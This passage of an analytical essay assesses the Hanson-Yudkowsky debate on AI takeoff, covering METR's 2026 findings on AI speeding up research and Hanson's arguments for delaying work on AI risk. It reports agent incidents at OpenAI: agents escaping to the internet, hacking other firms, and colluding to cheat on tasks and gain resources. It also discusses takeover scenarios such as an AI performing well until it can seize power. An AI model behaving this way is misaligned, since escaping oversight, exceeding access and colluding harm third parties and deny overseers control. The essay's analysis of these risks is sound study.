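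The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is also mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good architecture doesn't need centuries of human learning. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly. The more general systems that followed learned from a large share of what people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

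Yudkowsky later scored the debate very differently, saying that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had a simpler design and worked across more subjects than even he had told Hanson to expect. The reviewer searched the book but found no clear prediction that simple designs would generalise so well. Yudkowsky had made the narrower claim that an AI able to replace a human in demanding work, such as biology research, could also learn many other jobs. He also admitted that abilities had grown greatly through scaling alone, without the self-improvement he once thought they would need.

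That admission is close to what Hanson argued in *Foom Update* (2022). Recent systems were impressive, he wrote, but they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and the best one wasn't much better than the second or third. He granted that architecture had made a substantial difference. But he thought highly capable general AI was still a long way off, so he took all of this as only weak evidence about how it would arrive.

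### The record up to late 2026

Hanson wrongly expected brain emulation to come before AI, partly because he trusted older researchers' views of their own field. This mistake weakens his account of what would start the next growth mode, but it has little bearing on whether one project can outrun the rest. That depends on how teams improve their systems and copy one another.

Simple, general designs have also continued to improve with scale. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how broad a single system's abilities could be, and Hanson about how much hardware and human-written text such a system would need. The need for hardware makes a secret takeoff in somebody's basement much less likely.

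Hanson's best evidence is how close the leading projects are to one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best models anyone can download are only some months behind. The laboratories also sell access to their models, while UberTool was supposed to keep its tools to itself until it was ready to take over.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't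 have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Perhaps 80% of the current speed-up came from AI helping with the research. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause.

AI is now speeding up AI research, which Hanson could say in 2022 had not happened, but the speed-up is still far from foom. Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year, with humans doing much of the work, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. The main figures come from benchmark tests, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they may not carry over to messier work.

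The feedback loop may be stronger than a doubling of progress suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also comes from training compute, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes about four or nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settled on roughly ten times.

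Both Yudkowsky and Hanson could cite this calculation in their favour. If AI makes researchers ten times faster, the loop Yudkowsky described is already strong, and Cotra warned that it could compound very quickly. But a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the rate of progress because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which run on chips that other companies make. Hanson had argued that this kind of dependence on suppliers would hold a leader back. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

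Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Other companies could apparently use what Anthropic had learned, as Hanson would expect, but Anthropic was trying to keep it from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models that the public can't use are included. Comparing the models on sale may therefore make the race look closer than it is.

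The value of a short lead depends on how fast everyone is improving. Suppose the second-best project is always three months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader has eight times the ability of the second-best project. Hanson himself forecasts an economy that doubles about every month, so copying would have to speed up as much as growth does for rivals to stay as close as they are now.

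## Why Hanson would not put AI catastrophe first

Hanson's doubts about local takeoff also affect when he thinks people should start preparing. If one AI could suddenly overpower everyone, all useful work would have to happen beforehand, and since nobody could tell when that would happen, it would make sense to start at once. Hanson accepted this reasoning in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that researches the future of AI. But he thought such a takeoff unlikely, and he wanted to know why many people who no longer expected one still treated AI risk as urgent.

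### Waiting until there is something to work on

Hanson gave two reasons to wait. People will know more once they can see how advanced AI works and how firms use it, and money saved now will pay for more work later. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers do study disasters that have never happened, such as the failure of a new nuclear plant, but they start from a particular design and ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke.

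The value of saving depends on how long the wait is. If savings earn 5% a year above inflation, a dollar grows to about $130 in a century but only $1.40 in seven years.

Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI researchers often said 40 or 50 years, but when asked when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates that he recalled as about twice as far off. He preferred to ask them how far their own specialities had come in the past twenty years, because they knew exactly which problems they had failed to solve.

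He also thought AI was unlikely to arrive unexpectedly soon. Suppose AI depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, with an average wait of two centuries. Then the chance that it arrives next year is 0.5%, which he considered high enough to justify acting now. If AI instead needs many small advances and most are still missing, the chance is far lower.

Hanson still wanted some people working on AI risk, perhaps between a dozen and a hundred, partly so that someone could tell when more should join. But he thought it took up too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. He also feared that the public would stop listening before the danger became real, much as it had learned to ignore enthusiasts who kept announcing that it was time to colonise space.

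Jobs were one sign to watch. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and tried to predict those ratings from other facts about each job. Pay, employment and existing measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation, while the 25 most useful job features explained about 55%. According to Hanson's summary in *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*, the strongest predictor was whether the pace of work depended on the speed of equipment, which suggests ordinary machinery more than AI. The best predictors didn't change over the twenty years, and average automation didn't change significantly. Increases in a job's automation didn't predict changes in its pay or in the number of people doing it.

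The experts' standards may have drifted, so that a job they rated as highly automated in 1999 would have been rated lower in 2019. Scholl and Hanson acknowledged that, in that case, automation could have increased greatly without showing up in their data. They also concluded that workers have little to fear if an automation revolution does come. That doesn't follow, since two decades without a revolution can't show what one would do to wages. It also seems inconsistent with Hanson's essay on uploads, in which cheap copies push wages down to subsistence.

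Hanson had already bet on the question in *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), staking $1,200 against Chris Hallquist's $100 that labour's share of American income, then about 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. At those odds, he would profit on average if the chance of such a fall was below about 8%. On 1 January 2025, he recorded that he had won but couldn't find Hallquist. He was right that automation would not transform the economy within a decade, though only an enormous change could have made him lose.

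The case for waiting looks weaker in 2026. Hanson had said in the interview that people should work on concrete failures once they had "concrete systems" to worry about. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he wrote that no recent machine learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares had reason to emphasise these events, since their book a year earlier had argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone,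 but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents misbehaved.

This meets Hanson's condition for working on actual failures. He could fairly point out that the problems appeared on a small scale first, as he had expected, and that none of them was a catastrophe. But outsiders can't respond to a warning that a company keeps to itself, and OpenAI gave no real account of the summer's events until the end of July. It emerged in August that the events were worse than its first announcements had implied.

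His timetable has held up worse. Hanson thought it made sense to build up a research field only shortly before it was needed. If that takes ten years, starting now is about ninety years too early for a need a century away, but three years too late for one seven years away. Seven years after the interview, AI is speeding up the research that produces its successors, as METR found at Anthropic, and a wait of at least a century looks far too long. Hanson could still argue that abstract work done in 2019 was of little use to engineers dealing with the agents of 2026, and the incidents don't settle whether he would be right.

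### Law instead of shared values

Most people obey the law whether or not they share their neighbours' values, and Hanson thinks AI systems could do the same. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists Hanson's 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values* among his main writings on alignment.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson imagined a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already have to guard against managers and generals who stop obeying them, and Hanson saw no reason to worry more about a stranger's firm being taken over by an AI than by a group of humans. For cars and planes, which can hurt bystanders, he thought liability insurance was enough.

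He extended this to violent revolt in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He asked why today's workers don't kill all retirees and take their savings, a question similar to his 1994 example of short people plotting against tall ones. He thinks workers hold back mainly because they fear punishment and becoming the next victims, rather than out of kindness. He expected the same fears to restrain AI systems, which many competing organisations would supply. He also repeated his advice against enslaving minds that might resent it, adding that owning an AI would be worth little more than hiring one at subsistence wages.

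The taxi firm catches its scheduler because the scheduler does its job badly. An AI that planned to seize power would have good reason to do the job well until it no longer needed the firm, so the firm would see no warning in its revenue. Punishment has a similar limit. A 10% chance of a $20,000 fine should deter a thief who stands to gain $1,000, because the fine costs $2,000 on average. But if the thief can abolish the court, no fine will deter him, however large.

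Hanson answers that critics can't use an AI's overwhelming intelligence to explain how it became overwhelming. It would first have to get past its owners and rival systems while its abilities were still ordinary. This is a good reply to the scenario in which a single AI secretly becomes vastly more intelligent, but not to one in which people gradually hand power to AI systems that are all behaving well. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who replied to Hanson in January 2024, thought Hanson assumed too readily that the laws that protect humans would still bind AIs once they hold most of the means of force. He also thought Hanson moved too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values much like ours.

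A reader of Carlsmith's essay offered a better defence of Hanson, arguing that clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight but don't try, because they don't think of themselves as one side. AIs may not form a side either. In 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another against their instructions, which counts somewhat against this argument. But those agents all came from one company and were presumably much more alike than clever people are, so their cooperation doesn't show that the agents of rival companies would join forces. It does suggest that copies of one popular model, working for thousands of different employers, would be poor guards against one another.

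Hanson also denies that an agent becomes harder to control as it gets smarter. Economists have studied how employees exploit employers who can't monitor them. He says this work doesn't support the idea that the losses grow with the gap in intelligence. But those studies were of humans, and the gap between an employee and an employer may be tiny compared with the one that worries Yudkowsky. Insurance doesn't help much in the worst case, because if everyone is dead, there is nobody to pay.

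### Descendants who don't share our values

Hanson doubts that the future would turn out as people wanted even if they kept control of AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he argues that human cultures can take very different forms and have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. Our descendants would then soon have values very unlike ours, and they might arrive while we were still alive and too weak to resist them.

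Hanson thinks people fear this future when they imagine machines in it but hardly notice it when they imagine grandchildren instead. He calls this "othering", or treating a group as an enemy because it seems unlike us.

He made the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. As he summarises their argument, knowing how a mind came about tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Few observers could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or invent contraception. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and killing us would help them achieve most goals they might have.

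In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), written on the day the book came out, Hanson objected that this reasoning proves too much because it also applies to human descendants, whom natural selection and training change as well. If we can't predict what they will want either, and they will be far more powerful than us, then by the same logic they will kill us, and we ought to prevent any descendants who differ from us. He also doubted that training is no guide to later behaviour. He thought people might have a long time to watch what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like, whereas the book assumes that all human influence comes early.

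Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of the review, thought even the ice cream was predictable. He argued that an animal that needs calories will evolve a rough way of detecting them, and that something new that sets off the detector will appeal to it. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. If Lieder is right about the simple cases, developers may anticipate some of the ways training goes wrong, but Grunewald's examples suggest they would miss many others.

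Some people told Hanson that AI was different because it might change much faster. He replied that human culture could change quickly too. He also wasn't sure why clock time should matter, because he thought the relevant measure was how much the creatures involved had experienced. Others said that human wants are less flexible than an AI's, but he thought culture made humans flexible enough.

The comparison with descendants overlooks how much human generations share. A human child starts with a human brain and body and needs years of care from adults, and grown children rarely kill their parents even when they reject everything their parents believed. An AI might share none of this with us. Hanson says people who make this point can't explain much about why it should hold, but he hasn't shown that it doesn't. His objection also works only if fearing our human descendants is absurd, so it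 gives someone who finds both futures alarming no reason to fear AI less.

Carlsmith also argued that if Hanson is right, and our descendants would drift even without AI until their world was worthless by our standards, then anyone who wants the future to be good should want more control over how values change. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. But almost anyone is glad that nobody gave them different values, and that would include creatures who wanted to maximise suffering. Carlsmith would rather ask whether the Greeks, after hearing our reasons, would be pleased with how we turned out. Perhaps Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

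Carlsmith shared some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling people who don't exist yet. He also treated the worry about values as separate from the worry about murder, since a person can accept that strangers will control the future and still object to being killed by them.

### AI as acceleration

By 2026 Hanson had turned this comparison into a general view of AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argued that most of the problems people have with AI are problems they have with the future, and that AI might only bring them sooner. Wages, for instance, have stayed above subsistence because wealth has grown faster than population. He expected this to end with or without AI, once someone found a way to increase the number of workers very quickly. He also wrote that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of AI. This is hard to accept, because he had recently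 expected human-level AI to take a century or more.

He now worries more about cultural drift, his term for shared norms changing in harmful directions because selection among cultures has weakened. For most of history there were many separate cultures, they changed slowly, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Capitalism then brought new wealth, and people spent much of it on shielding the rest of life, including love, parenting and government, from competition. Firms that work badly still fail, which keeps business practices in order, but those other parts of life now change quickly, with little to weed out harmful changes.

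In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggested that AI could remedy cultural drift. He observed that people who would never let markets run more of human life seem more willing to let markets run AIs. Competition could then produce AI cultures that work, if human-level AI or emulation arrives before our civilisation declines. He thought people might lose this chance by loving AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or by fearing them so much that they pass laws tying AIs to human culture in the name of alignment.

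A reader asked why anyone would want better-adapted AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. The question has no good answer within Hanson's theory, because selection favours whatever survives and spreads, and it could end cultural drift by replacing humans.

Calling AI an acceleration also makes it sound less dangerous than it may be. Families and governments have time to adapt if wages fall to subsistence over three centuries, but if the fall takes three years, a forty-year-old worker with no savings may starve. To address this risk, Hanson proposed in Quillette that people, or benefactors on their behalf, buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance". The policy would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs, and it would be funded by a worldwide portfolio of assets that AI makes more valuable, such as hardware, energy, patents and land. If market prices implied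 a 5% chance of that happening, a policy paying $100,000 would cost about $5,000 before the insurer's expenses. He preferred this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the AI industry might be concentrated in a few countries, leaving the others with little to tax.

The insurance is sensible only because speed matters to people alive today, so Hanson can't also dismiss the speed of AI on the grounds that clock time is unimportant.

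### What a 1% risk is worth

In 2024, Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI catastrophe, put Hanson's probability of AI doom below 1%. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. A 0.1% chance would still amount to eight million. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said that effort should be roughly proportional to a scenario's probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. In 1996, he told the Extropians to be obsessive about finding disasters and avoiding them.

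His argument about law and competition can't justify the low priority by itself, because it is already one of his reasons for thinking the probability is low. The argument about descendants might persuade someone who cares mainly about what values prevail in a thousand years, but it doesn't justify the low priority either, because the 80 million are people alive now.

The argument therefore depends mostly on timing. If early work could reduce a 1% risk by just a thousandth of its size, it would save 80,000 lives on average. To justify waiting, Hanson has to show that early work would achieve less than this, that the same people and money would do more good elsewhere, or that raising the alarm does harm. In 2019 he could say that nobody knew what the dangerous systems would look like, so early work would probably not apply to them. Engineers now have 19 published cases to study, so he would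 need a different reason for telling them to wait.
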